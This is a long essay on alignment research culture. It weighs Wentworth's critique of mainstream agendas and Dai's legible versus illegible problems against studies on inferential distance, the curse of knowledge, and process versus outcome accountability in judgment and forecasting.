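A reply from the MATS fellowship objected to the story of Alice and Bob on the grounds that theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge describe the worst case, and nobody has proved that a practical method is impossible. The reply compared them to the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. No one knows a fast method for every map, but some restricted kinds of map are easy, and real AI systems might also be easier than the worst case. On this view, Alice would be the one who flinched, because she gave up at the first obstacle.

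According to the same reply, new research directions often come from repeated work on old ones, because researchers who try a method on a real model see where it fails and learn something that theory hadn't suggested. The reply cited experiments in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. MATS has a stake in this, since it trains many of the researchers Wentworth criticizes, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

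But it answers only part of Wentworth's complaint. The new directions it describes mostly lie within the existing approach, and he could say that they widen the range of tractable problems without reaching the ones that need to be solved. The published experiments show that debate can help today's models. He thinks people avoid the question of whether it would help with an AI much more capable than its judge.

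Another reader objected to his argument by citing the history of AI. Researchers in language and computer vision used to insist, with arguments about the essence of language, that neural networks learned only surface patterns and had made no progress on real understanding. They badly underestimated what networks would later do. Alignment could be different, because a method that seems to work on weak systems can fail on strong ones, but the example is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a whole line of work misses the point.

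Wentworth doesn't try to prove that the field is on the wrong track. He writes that answering every researcher's defense of their own work would take hundreds of pages, so he links to earlier critiques and asks people to argue there. He admits that this is unfair to the researchers he describes, and apologizes. A defender in the later discussion thought critics were wrong to assume that Wentworth had no argument just because he hadn't repeated it.

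The omission still weakens the essay, because Wentworth's account of flinching depends on the missing argument. Bob's choice of debate is a flinch if debate is a dead end and a sensible decision otherwise. Readers can't tell which it is by speculating about Bob's motives, and Wentworth has said in advance that he would treat Bob's reasons as rationalizations. This part of the essay is therefore hard to argue with in the bad sense, by Van Nostrand's standard.

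Reviewers on LessWrong divided along these lines about a year later. One scored *The Field of AI Alignment* at −4, calling much of it "armchair psychologizing" and saying it got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS participants. This reviewer thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to tractable problems. Another gave it +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people with good taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

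An organizer of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, was uneasy about the compliment. The organizer also wants more mathematical research on alignment, but thought dismissing nearly everyone else's work was unfair and would make such research harder to advocate. A fellow researcher added that people who reject the mainstream have to show why, ideally with an experiment or a working model. Doing this persuades others, and it is also one of the main ways critics can find out whether they are fooling themselves.

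### What holders of the position owe other people

Dai would probably accept much of that burden. When readers told him that people in the field already followed his reasoning implicitly, he answered that unless someone stated it, nobody could explain to researchers working on visible problems why they should switch. He thought even MIRI was choosing its message badly because it lacked explicit reasoning. MIRI warns mainly about misaligned AI taking over, so if someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public might see no reason to wait, even though many other problems remained.

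Dai's argument began as an unexplained bad feeling about a colleague's new job. Kulveit would say that such feelings deserve attention before anyone can defend them, and in this case paying attention was useful. But readers found the weak premise only after Dai had written the argument down. One reader also noticed that it resembled a method for choosing projects that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described in a 2023 talk, which was to ask what research could improve the plans that AI companies would eventually follow. That reader suggested that the two camps disagree mainly about which problems companies will notice on their own as AI becomes more capable. This disagreement is more useful than one about whether to work on "illegible" problems, because people can write down their predictions and check them.

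Dai and Wentworth recommend nearly opposite remedies. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see how to start on the hard problems, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the current field. Dai doubts that a company would adopt the solution to a problem it doesn't know it has. In a reply on the EA Forum copy of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he urged philosophers to make such problems clear to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, and said that trying to solve them directly was probably not the best use of philosophers' time.

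Funders would have to distinguish a researcher who is clarifying an obscure problem from one who is wasting time, and one of Dai's readers observed that they can't do this when the problem is illegible. Alice's case suggests a partial answer. After a few months, she understood how and why her problem was hard, but she had no results when she left. A funder who took Dai's advice would have paid her to write up what she understood, and other researchers could then have checked whether the obstacle was real.

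## When an argument looks illegible because the reader lacks the background

If a funder paid Alice to write up why her problem was hard, some readers would probably find the result convincing and others baffling, depending on what they already knew. People on LessWrong call this gap in background inferential distance, which LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines as the number of steps or concepts that one person has to share before another can understand the point. The distance depends on both people, so it can differ between readers of the same argument. Epistemic legibility is more about whether a reader who understands a claim can check it.

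A researcher who seems unable to justify an agenda may therefore have a good argument but be leaving out earlier steps that the listener doesn't know.

### Why people expect one step

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people systematically underestimate the inferential distance between themselves and their listeners, and he blames evolution. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people without writing, so everyone had much the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to explain where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. If someone made a claim with no obvious support, the others could safely assume he was lying or foolish, rather than that he had studied a subject they had never heard of.

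Some scientific conclusions are now a hundred steps from common knowledge, but Yudkowsky thinks speakers and listeners still expect only one step. He imagines a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a powerful argument, because physicists learn a long history of simple theories succeeding. Someone who doesn't know that history finds it only mildly interesting and thinks the biologist is arrogant for relying on it so heavily, while the biologist concludes that the listener is an idiot.

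Yudkowsky advises explainers to build from what the audience already accepts. Most explainers who fail go back one step when they need to go back two or more. He also warns them not to hint that the audience is a dozen steps behind, because people find that condescending. Someone with a long argument therefore sounds mad if they state the conclusion straight away, and evasive if they say that the listener has to learn several other things first.

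Yudkowsky has had this trouble himself. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer cites him and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people with "preposterous" beliefs. Yudkowsky's theory predicts this reaction, but people also react this way to ideas that really are preposterous.

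He gives no evidence for the evolutionary story, but his advice requires only that people misjudge what others will understand, which psychologists have tested.

### The tapping study and related experiments

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a popular song, such as "Happy Birthday", for a listener who tried to name it. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, expected listeners to recognize about half of the songs. The listeners heard only the taps and recognized 3 out of 120, or 2.5%, according to the University of Arizona.

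People who know something overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *Political polarization* (2023) lists several professions in which researchers have studied it. For example, lawyers may overestimate what jurors know about the reliability of memory, and safety inspectors may assume that site supervisors know the best practices.

In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) gave 131 students 40 trivia questions. After each question, the students saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other people would know it without studying. They went through all the questions three times. By the third round they knew far more answers, but their estimates of what others knew had become less accurate, and they were worse at telling which questions others would find hard. Both declines were modest,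 at around 0.3 standard deviations.

As the students learned, their own experience stopped being informative about what others would find difficult. A student who has just failed to answer a question has a clue that it is difficult, but loses that clue after learning the answer. Projecting their own knowledge onto everyone else doesn't explain the problem, because Tullis and Feder found that students relied on their own experience less as they learned, and that making them rely on it even less didn't help. If researchers lose the same kind of clue about arguments, one who has spent ten years on an argument may no longer remember which step is hard.

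Listeners misjudge their own understanding too. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau, Geipel and colleagues sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back. One person said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings by tone of voice. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time but thought they had chosen it 85% of the time, while speakers thought they had been understood 70% of the time. When both people believed the message had got through, they were wrong about half the time.

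A little familiarity with a language can make people overestimate their understanding by more. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) gave Italians a similar task, using recordings in languages they didn't speak, along with a translation of each sentence. With Spanish, the Italians were right about 40% of the time and thought they were right 80% of the time. With a Chinese dialect, they were right 26% of the time, which is about chance, and thought they were right 54% of the time.

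Machine-learning researchers who read about alignment theory may be in a similar position to the Italians. They use words like "agent", "goal" and "optimization" every day, so they may not notice when a theorist means something else by them.

None of these experiments tested a research argument. Tapping removes the melody, and the phrases in the voice studies were ambiguous on purpose, whereas an author can add whatever a reader needs. Lau and colleagues think their results apply directly to one-way communication such as lectures and emails, but only tentatively to conversation, where people can ask questions. They also cite a study in which conversation failed, between hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern didn't identify the information the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns thought the handovers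 had gone well.

It can also be sensible to start by assuming that other people know what you know. *What's in a Name?* makes this point about conversation, where partners are usually fairly similar and can correct the assumption as they go. An alignment researcher talking to a colleague in the next office will mostly be right to assume this, but a public post reaches people with very different backgrounds, most of whom never reply to correct it.

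These experiments are therefore good evidence that an author's feeling of having been clear is unreliable, but we can't infer from them how large the effect is for a six-step argument.

### One alignment argument as a ladder

In his December 2021 research plan, *The Plan*, Wentworth claims that the field doesn't yet understand alignment well enough for cycles of testing and improvement to make meaningful progress. Many machine-learning researchers find this claim strange. Researchers can invent measures of alignment and improve models against them, but he compares this to trying to reach the moon by building gliders that fly farther and farther.

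The table breaks a version of this argument into six steps. The fourth comes from Yudkowsky's argument that humanity may get only one critical try. The readers are invented, but their objections are common.

| What the reader has to accept | Who might stop here | What they would say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated testing improves whatever the tests measure, which may not be what you want. | Almost nobody in machine learning | "Of course. People overfit to benchmarks all the time." |
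| 2. Tests record behavior, and models with different goals can behave alike in a test. | A policymaker who thinks engineers write a model's goals into its code | "Why don't they just look up what the goal is?" |
| 3. A much more capable model will have options that no tested model had, and may behave differently there. | An engineer who works on products | "Then add those situations to the tests." |
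| 4. Some failures may be impossible to repair after they happen. | A researcher who studies how models fail | "Weaker models will fail first, and we'll learn from them." |
| 5. So researchers need to know why a method works before they can trust it on a new kind of system. | An experimental alignment researcher | "Engineers often get things working before anyone knows why." |
| 6. Nobody can explain this properly yet, because nobody has good general definitions of "goal" and "agent". | A theorist with a different agenda | "We can catch a model lying without defining an agent." |

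Some of Wentworth's questions begin to make sense after the sixth step, such as whether an *E. coli* bacterium is an agent and whether it has a model of the world. A definition that worked for bacteria, cats and markets as well as neural networks would be more likely to work for future AI. Someone who hears these questions before the argument behind them will reasonably wonder about the judgment of a person who worries about AI catastrophe and studies bacteria.

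The readers in the table stop for different reasons. The policymaker doesn't know that developers train models rather than write their goals by hand, and a paragraph of explanation would probably be enough. The researcher who studies failures may understand the fourth step and think it is false. More background won't change her mind, and it would be insulting to assume that it should. Wentworth agrees with part of the fifth objection. He points out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he expects engineering to help alignment theory in the same way.

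When readers resist an argument, its author should ask them for the first step they don't follow and, separately, the first step they don't believe. Only the first answer is about inferential distance. Nobody seems to have collected such answers from many readers, so we don't know how much of the field's illegibility comes from missing background. Missing background can't be the main reason Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree, since each has had more than a decade to learn the other's premises.

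A long argument should also be less convincing, even to someone who understands all of it. If a reader gives each of the six steps a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.9^6, or about 53%. At 80% per step, it falls to about 26%.

### Telling distance from emptiness

In Newton's experiment, the tappers always had a real song in mind. Someone who tapped at random but sincerely believed it was a song would have been just as frustrated with the listeners, who would have heard much the same knocking. Readers of an obscure research agenda are in a harder position than Newton's listeners because they don't know whether the agenda has a coherent argument behind it.

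This makes inferential distance an easy excuse. An author with no argument can tell every critic to do more reading, and can treat their confusion as a sign of how advanced the idea is. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't support this. He thinks the speaker is responsible for arguing step by step from what the audience already accepts, and that if you don't go back far enough, you're "just talking to yourself".

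A reader can reasonably ask the author to explain part of the argument. Someone who reads only its first three steps still learns something useful about testing models, whatever they think of the rest. They can also say where they got lost, and a good explainer can work on that step. I would be suspicious of an author who can't say which idea a reader is missing, or whose explanation is worthwhile only once the reader has accepted all of it.

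It also helps to ask several people who say they understand the idea to apply it separately. Three of them could each sort ten new cases by whether the idea applies. If they were guessing, all three would agree on about two or three cases. If they agree on nine, the idea has some content that people can pass on, but if they agree on only three, each may have read their own meaning into a vague idea.

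The most useful people to ask are those who worked to understand the idea and then rejected it. A reader who can correctly predict what an author would say about a new case, and who still thinks the author is wrong, is good evidence that there was something to understand. Admirers are weaker evidence, because people who find nothing in an agenda tend to leave, while those who feel they understand it stay. Asking readers whether they understand isn't enough either, since most of Lau and colleagues' listeners would have said yes.

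An idea can pass all of these tests and still be false. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently about the stars but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens. Two astrologers from the same school might well agree on a new case, and a skeptic could learn to read a horoscope correctly. Passing the tests shows only that an idea has enough content to be worth arguing about.

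Predictions can help with that, and an author can make them before anyone else follows the reasoning. In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes two ways in which theory might soon make questions about agents open to experiment, but doesn't expect either to be "legibly plausible" to other people yet. He also predicts that within about five years the field will go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a general roadmap. Those five years end this month. There was little sign of a shared roadmap by 2025, when Carlsmith found people still split over the value of conceptual work. Wentworth did say that he might have a workable approach that nobody else adopted. An outsider can't easily check whether he does, but can count the missed forecast for the whole field as evidence against the plan.

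### Who pays to shorten the distance

One remedy is distillation, which means rewriting difficult research so that readers need less background to follow it. Maxwell did this for Faraday's work, and Shah did it for the debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo.

Suppose a good introduction to a research agenda takes 100 hours to write and saves each reader five. It is well worth writing for 200 readers, because it saves them 1,000 hours, but for ten readers it saves only 50 and isn't worth writing unless it attracts people who would otherwise have given up. Unusual agendas have few readers at first, partly because they are hard to follow, so often nobody writes introductions to the work that requires the most background.

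Even in the good case, the author spends the 100 hours and the readers save time. The author may also explain the material badly if they have forgotten what beginners find difficult. Someone who learned it last month may remember where they got stuck, and their time costs less, but they are more likely to have misunderstood something, perhaps while feeling sure of it. If they write the explanation, the author should therefore read the draft, which takes an hour or two instead of 100.

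Both of them should then try it on a reader from the intended audience. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) had students read stories in which a man leaves a friend a sarcastic voicemail about a dance class. The students knew that the man had hated the class, and they tended to assume that the friend would hear the sarcasm, even though the friend didn't know this. Some students then learned only whether they had guessed the friend's reaction correctly, while others read how the friend had actually taken the message. Both groups corrected their answers for that story, but only the second became less biased on later ones. An author can get the second kind of feedback by asking a test reader to explain the argument back, rather than asking whether it was clear, since a reader who says yes may still have misunderstood it.

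Shortcuts can also mislead. The comparison with gliders makes Wentworth's conclusion easy to grasp in one sentence, because everyone knows that gliders can't reach the moon. But it gives no reason to think that alignment is like reaching the moon and unlike, say, building a safer car, which engineers do by testing and improving. A reader who remembers only the gliders may feel they have understood the argument when they have skipped most of its steps.

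It makes sense for funders to pay for distillation, since they have to judge the agendas and would also spend less effort understanding them. They would have to accept that a newcomer who spends three months on it will have no new result to show. They could reasonably ask instead for five researchers from outside the agenda who can now explain it correctly, including at least one who thinks it is wrong.

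## Whether having to justify a judgment improves it

A researcher who expects a funder to ask for reasons may think differently even before the funder asks. Psychologists call this expectation "accountability". For more than forty years, they have studied it by comparing people who are told they will have to justify a judgment with people who won't have to.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research to find out when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged, or makes it worse. They concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they commit to a view, people have to learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also has to care about accuracy and about how people reached their answer.

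Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who did much of this work, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He called the useful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" and said that people also need to respect the audience. People tend to move toward what the audience wants to hear when they know what that is, and to defend a view they have already committed to.

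### Known and unknown audiences

One experiment produced all of these reactions. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. The rest expected to defend their views to another participant in a recorded conversation, and were told either nothing about that person's views, that the person was consistently liberal, or that the person was consistently conservative.

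Participants wrote their thoughts on each issue either before or after they took a position. The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty was barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position |
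|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views made people's thinking more complex if they hadn't yet taken a position, but every kind of audience made it simpler if they had. Those who had taken a position also knew about the conversation from the start, but had to commit to it before they had time to think. Their one-sided thoughts are close to what Kulveit predicted people would produce under pressure to give reasons.

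People who knew their audience's views shifted their own views toward them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, people who answered to nobody averaged 4.80. Those who expected to talk to a liberal averaged 5.49, and those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37. This shift occurred only among people who wrote down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these people imagined how the other person saw the issue and adopted some of that view. If so, people who conform may sincerely believe they reached the conclusion themselves.

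Complex thoughts aren't necessarily correct, and the experiment had no right answers to compare them with. Even the group with the most complex thoughts averaged only about 2 out of 7 for complexity. Some other experiments did measure accuracy. In a 1987 study by Tetlock and Kim, people who expected to justify their predictions were better at predicting how others had answered a personality test, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

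Professionals also adjust to their audience. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### More attention to irrelevant details

When accountability makes people think harder, they may think about the wrong things. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied (3 or 31), which most people would consider useful evidence. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that his friends thought him honest, and that he had never dated one person for more than two months.

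The researchers had chosen these extra details because at least 80% of a separate group of students rated each one worthless for predicting grades. Earlier experiments had shown that such details still make people's predictions less extreme, as if they diluted the useful evidence. Accountability strengthened this effect, even though the researchers told participants that they might not find the information useful.

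Accountable participants also responded more to relevant extra evidence, such as whether Robert enjoyed his courses. They tried to use more of the information they had, but were no better at judging which facts mattered. A grant reviewer who has to justify a score could easily make the same mistake, because every detail in a proposal looks like something a careful reviewer should consider.

Hall (2015) mentions other studies that link accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations.

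### When the answer is a sum and when it isn't

The explicit-reasoning norm mostly requires process accountability, in which other people judge how someone reached a decision, whatever the result. Under outcome accountability, they judge only whether the decision turned out right. Which works better seems to depend partly on how the available clues combine to give the answer.

Suppose a funder scores three projects from 0 to 5 on importance and feasibility. The funder could value each project by adding its two scores or by multiplying them.

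| Project | Importance | Feasibility | Value if the scores add | Value if the scores multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the funder adds the scores, an extra point of importance is always worth the same amount, so the funder can consider each score separately and explain the method in a sentence. If the funder multiplies them, an extra point of importance adds three points to Project B's total and nothing to Project C's, so neither score can be judged alone. Psychologists call the first kind of task elemental, or additive, and the second kind configural, because its answer depends on the whole configuration of clues.

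In 2011 de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga compared process accountability with outcome accountability. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), people who had to justify their process made more accurate judgments than people who had to justify their results in an additive task, but not in a configural task, where the correct answers followed a quadratic rule.

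De Langhe and colleagues attributed this difference to how people approach the two kinds of task. In additive tasks, people usually work out how much each clue matters and add up the effects. Process accountability seemed to help some people do this more consistently, especially those who scored low on a rationality scale. In many configural tasks, people instead compare a new case with similar ones they remember. If they make this comparison more or less automatically, extra care may not help.

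Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that people who know they must explain their judgments might switch to explicit rules, because rules are easier to describe. That would improve their judgments in additive tasks but harm them in configural ones. The prediction is similar to Kulveit's worry about a Go grandmaster who has to choose moves he can justify.

They tested it by having people estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were on a scale from 0 to 50. The bugs differed in the length of their legs, antennae and wings, and in the number of spots on their backs. In the additive version, each feature contributed a fixed amount of poison for every step in its size or number. In the configural version, some features also multiplied one another's effects. Participants judged 25 bugs ten times each and saw the correct answer after every judgment. Then they judged 15 new bugs without feedback.

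In 20 of the 250 practice rounds, chosen at random, one group had to explain a judgment so that another person could reproduce it. Participants had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher if someone else could use the explanation to get close to their estimate.

Having to explain their judgments made no clear difference to people's accuracy in either task. On new configural bugs, the typical error was 6.2 points for people who had explained their judgments and 5.5 for those who hadn't. On additive bugs, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. People who explained their judgments were also no more likely to switch to explicit rules.

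Participants became less confident in a judgment right after explaining it. That may have been an improvement, since they generally thought their estimates were more accurate than they were. But explaining a judgment didn't make their next one any better.

This result partly conflicts with that of de Langhe and colleagues, but the two teams made different comparisons. De Langhe's team compared people who had to justify their process with people who had to justify their results, while Hoffmann's team compared them with people who didn't have to justify anything. De Langhe's result could therefore mean that process accountability helps, that outcome accountability hurts, or some of each. Everyone in the bug experiments also earned money for accuracy, so they already had a reason to try hard.

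In an earlier version of the paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017), Hoffmann and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates. In that study, too, people with process accountability were no more accurate overall than people with no accountability. But in one of its experiments, process accountability improved calibration, meaning that people's stated probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

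Hoffmann's configural experiment is a small piece of evidence against Kulveit's prediction that pressure to explain makes judgment worse. But participants spent only an afternoon working with imaginary bugs, which is too little practice to develop intuition like a grandmaster's, and they explained less than a tenth of their judgments.

### Ten months of forecasts

Most accountability experiments last a single session and use questions the experimenters can already answer. Forecasting is closer to research because nobody knows the answers yet. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of 2014.

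The researchers randomly assigned these forecasters to be judged only on accuracy, only on process, or on both equally ("hybrid accountability"). Everyone first took the same 90-minute course, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before and to review their past mistakes.

Chang and colleagues gave people in the process and hybrid groups a monthly process score out of 100. Half of it came from habits that had gone with accuracy in the tournament's first three years:

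- how often people updated each forecast
- how many links they put in their explanations
- how many news stories they opened on the site
- how many explanations they marked as especially useful

Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted, so they couldn't easily raise their scores just by adding links.

The other half came from forecasters in another part of the tournament, who rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they applied the course. On average, about 11 people rated each explanation, without seeing who wrote it or what probability the writer had given. This imitates the explicit-reasoning norm fairly well, because it rewards people for giving reasons that informed strangers find useful.

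To measure accuracy, the researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Suppose someone says that an event has a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening. The score is then:

- If it happens: (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125
- If it doesn't: (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, so the rule gives them no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

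Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They also tracked how often readers changed their own forecasts after reading someone's explanation.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the pooled forecasts (lower is better) | How often an explanation led a reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
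| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group judged on accuracy made the best pooled forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, a score of 0.277 is equivalent to always giving the correct answer a 63% chance, and a score of 0.330 to always giving it a 59% chance. The gap between individual forecasters was smaller, and it wasn't statistically significant on one of the two accuracy measures.

Individuals in these two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those judged on accuracy did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues think the people judged on accuracy were freer to experiment and learn what worked, while those judged on process stayed closer to the guidelines. In every group, people who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate, so the guidelines themselves weren't the problem.

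Differences in feedback may also explain part of the gap. People judged on accuracy received a score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month. People judged on process could see the outcomes but got no breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. More of the process group also dropped out. Among those who worked alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the accuracy group.

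The study also had a group with no accountability, whose pooled forecasts scored 0.411. This poor score is only weak evidence that judging forecasters on process is better than leaving them alone. Chang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to this group, but recruited them separately through press coverage, with fewer entry requirements, and gave them no training or feedback. Lack of training probably doesn't explain the score, because another group did well without training when judged on accuracy. But the lack of feedback might, and so might differences between the people. The experiment does provide good evidence that judging forecasters on accuracy works better than judging them on process.

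### Explanations that help other people

Organizations want forecasters to be accurate, but they also want colleagues to learn from the forecasters' reasoning. People judged on process were better at helping others learn. Readers would update their own forecasts about 106 times per 1,000 explanations from people judged on process, compared with 82 times per 1,000 from people judged on accuracy. About 85% of all updates in the study made the reader more accurate. At that rate, 1,000 explanations would lead to about 90 improved forecasts if they came from people judged on process, and about 70 if they came from people judged on accuracy.

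Each update improved accuracy by about the same amount in every group. The process group's explanations therefore helped readers by persuading them to update more often, not by giving them noticeably better information. Chang and colleagues warn that people may often misjudge how much they learn from one another's explanations.

This kind of persuasion helped because most of the updates were in the right direction. Readers had training in forecasting and weren't competing with the writers, who had no obvious reason to mislead them. An equally persuasive explanation from someone with a stake in the conclusion could do more harm than an unpersuasive one.

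The forecasters judged on process also saw examples of highly rated explanations each month, while those judged only on accuracy did not. These examples may partly explain why the first group's explanations were more persuasive, though any funder who wants useful explanations could provide examples too.

Hybrid accountability, which judges forecasters on both accuracy and process, looks like a good compromise. Forecasters judged this way were nearly as accurate as those judged only on accuracy, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters judged only on process. Chang and colleagues tested only equal weights, so their study doesn't show whether a different balance would work better.

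### Simple tasks, complex tasks and a lemonade stand

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, later found a similar result for complex work. Their review isn't independent evidence, because it combined nine experiments from seven papers, including those of Chang and de Langhe. They found no significant difference overall between the two kinds of accountability. But outcome accountability led to better performance in the six tasks they classed as complex, by about half a standard deviation, while process accountability did better in the three simple tasks, by almost a full standard deviation.

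The review's categories don't really support the argument that judging alignment researchers on outcomes is better because their work is complex. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task's complexity by how many steps it involved, how much coordination it needed and how much it changed over time. They gave the lowest possible score to thinking up new product ideas, which resembles research more than most of the other tasks do. They also rated de Langhe's task, predicting how popular phones would be, as complex as the forecasting tournament.

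Results also varied greatly within both categories, so the averages are a poor guide to results on a new task. The list of studies gives one computer simulation the same sample sizes as Chang's forecasters, apparently by mistake. If the calculations also used those sizes, they gave the simulation too much weight.

Accuracy may not be the only thing to measure, because someone choosing a research problem also has to decide whether to continue with a familiar approach or try another. *What I do or how I do it* (2021) describes an experiment on this choice, in which students ran a virtual lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They chose its location, the color and price of the lemonade, and how much sugar and lemon to use. In a letter, the previous manager recommended settings that made a decent profit, but he had never tried another location.

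The experiment measured exploration among 211 students by counting how often they made substantial changes away from the old location. Students who had to justify their strategy explored more on average, but this difference was mostly among students who also had to justify their profits. Among students who didn't have to justify their profits, having to justify their strategy made no significant difference.

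The same work included two surveys of employees, with 361 and 438 participants. In both surveys, people who felt more accountable for their process reported more exploration. The correlations were weak, though, and might only reflect that employees with more varied jobs have to explain themselves more often. More exploration also isn't always better. A student who keeps moving a profitable lemonade stand may be wasting time, and so may a researcher who changes agendas every six months.

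### What choosing an alignment problem resembles

Choosing an alignment problem looks more configural than additive. An important problem on which nobody can make progress is like Project C. If so, De Langhe's results suggest that judging people on process has no advantage over judging them on outcomes. But participants in these experiments could learn from the correct answers to many similar cases, and an alignment researcher doesn't have 250 agendas with known outcomes to study.

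Chang's forecasters faced real uncertainty, but they also got frequent feedback. Chang and colleagues think their results apply best to questions that resolve within one or two years, and they leave open whether the results would hold with fewer chances to learn. Alignment researchers get frequent feedback on experiments but rarely on research agendas.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses at length a similar problem in US intelligence agencies. Under the agencies' official standards, analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, state their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions. Muehlhauser asks for much the same in *Reasoning Transparency*. These standards mostly cover process, partly because accuracy is hard to score.

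Several of the difficulties that Tetlock and Mellers list would also arise in alignment research. If a researcher warns that a training method will produce deceptive models, and companies respond by changing the method, the warning may look mistaken because it prevented the problem. If the researcher predicts the problem within five years and it appears in seven, judges have to decide how much credit to give. And if no company adopts a proposed safety method, nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

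People can also manipulate outcome measures. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to make earnings rise steadily. Researchers judged on correct predictions could similarly choose easy questions.

But process accountability can become a ritual in which people focus their effort on looking rigorous. Someone who reaches an unpopular conclusion can also be punished if colleagues decide the reasoning must be bad. Outcome accountability gives that person a chance to be proved right later. Advocates of scoring outcomes therefore argue that rough measures of outcomes are much better than none.

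A funder could ask for both the reasons behind an agenda and, separately, predictions about what its first experiments will find. The predictions would give the researcher some of the feedback that Chang's forecasters had. They wouldn't show whether the agenda was worth choosing, so the funder would have to judge that mostly from the reasons.

The way a funder asks for reasons therefore matters a good deal. By the time a funder asks at a grant renewal, the researcher has spent a year or more on the agenda, and people are most likely to defend a choice after they have made it. A new applicant may be more open-minded but will often know what the funder believes. When Open Philanthropy published its views on AI, it also told applicants what it might want to hear.

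Keeping those views secret would lose the benefits of publishing them. But a funder could ask for reasons before a researcher has settled on an agenda, and could send applications to reviewers who disagree. An applicant who doesn't know which of them will read the proposal has more reason to consider objections from every side.

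## Whether experts' unspoken knowledge can be drawn out by interview

Reviewers who disagree may push an applicant to think harder, but they can't help much if she has never put her best reason into words. Asking her for the argument again probably won't draw it out, but a different kind of question might. Psychologists who study people at work have spent decades developing such questions.

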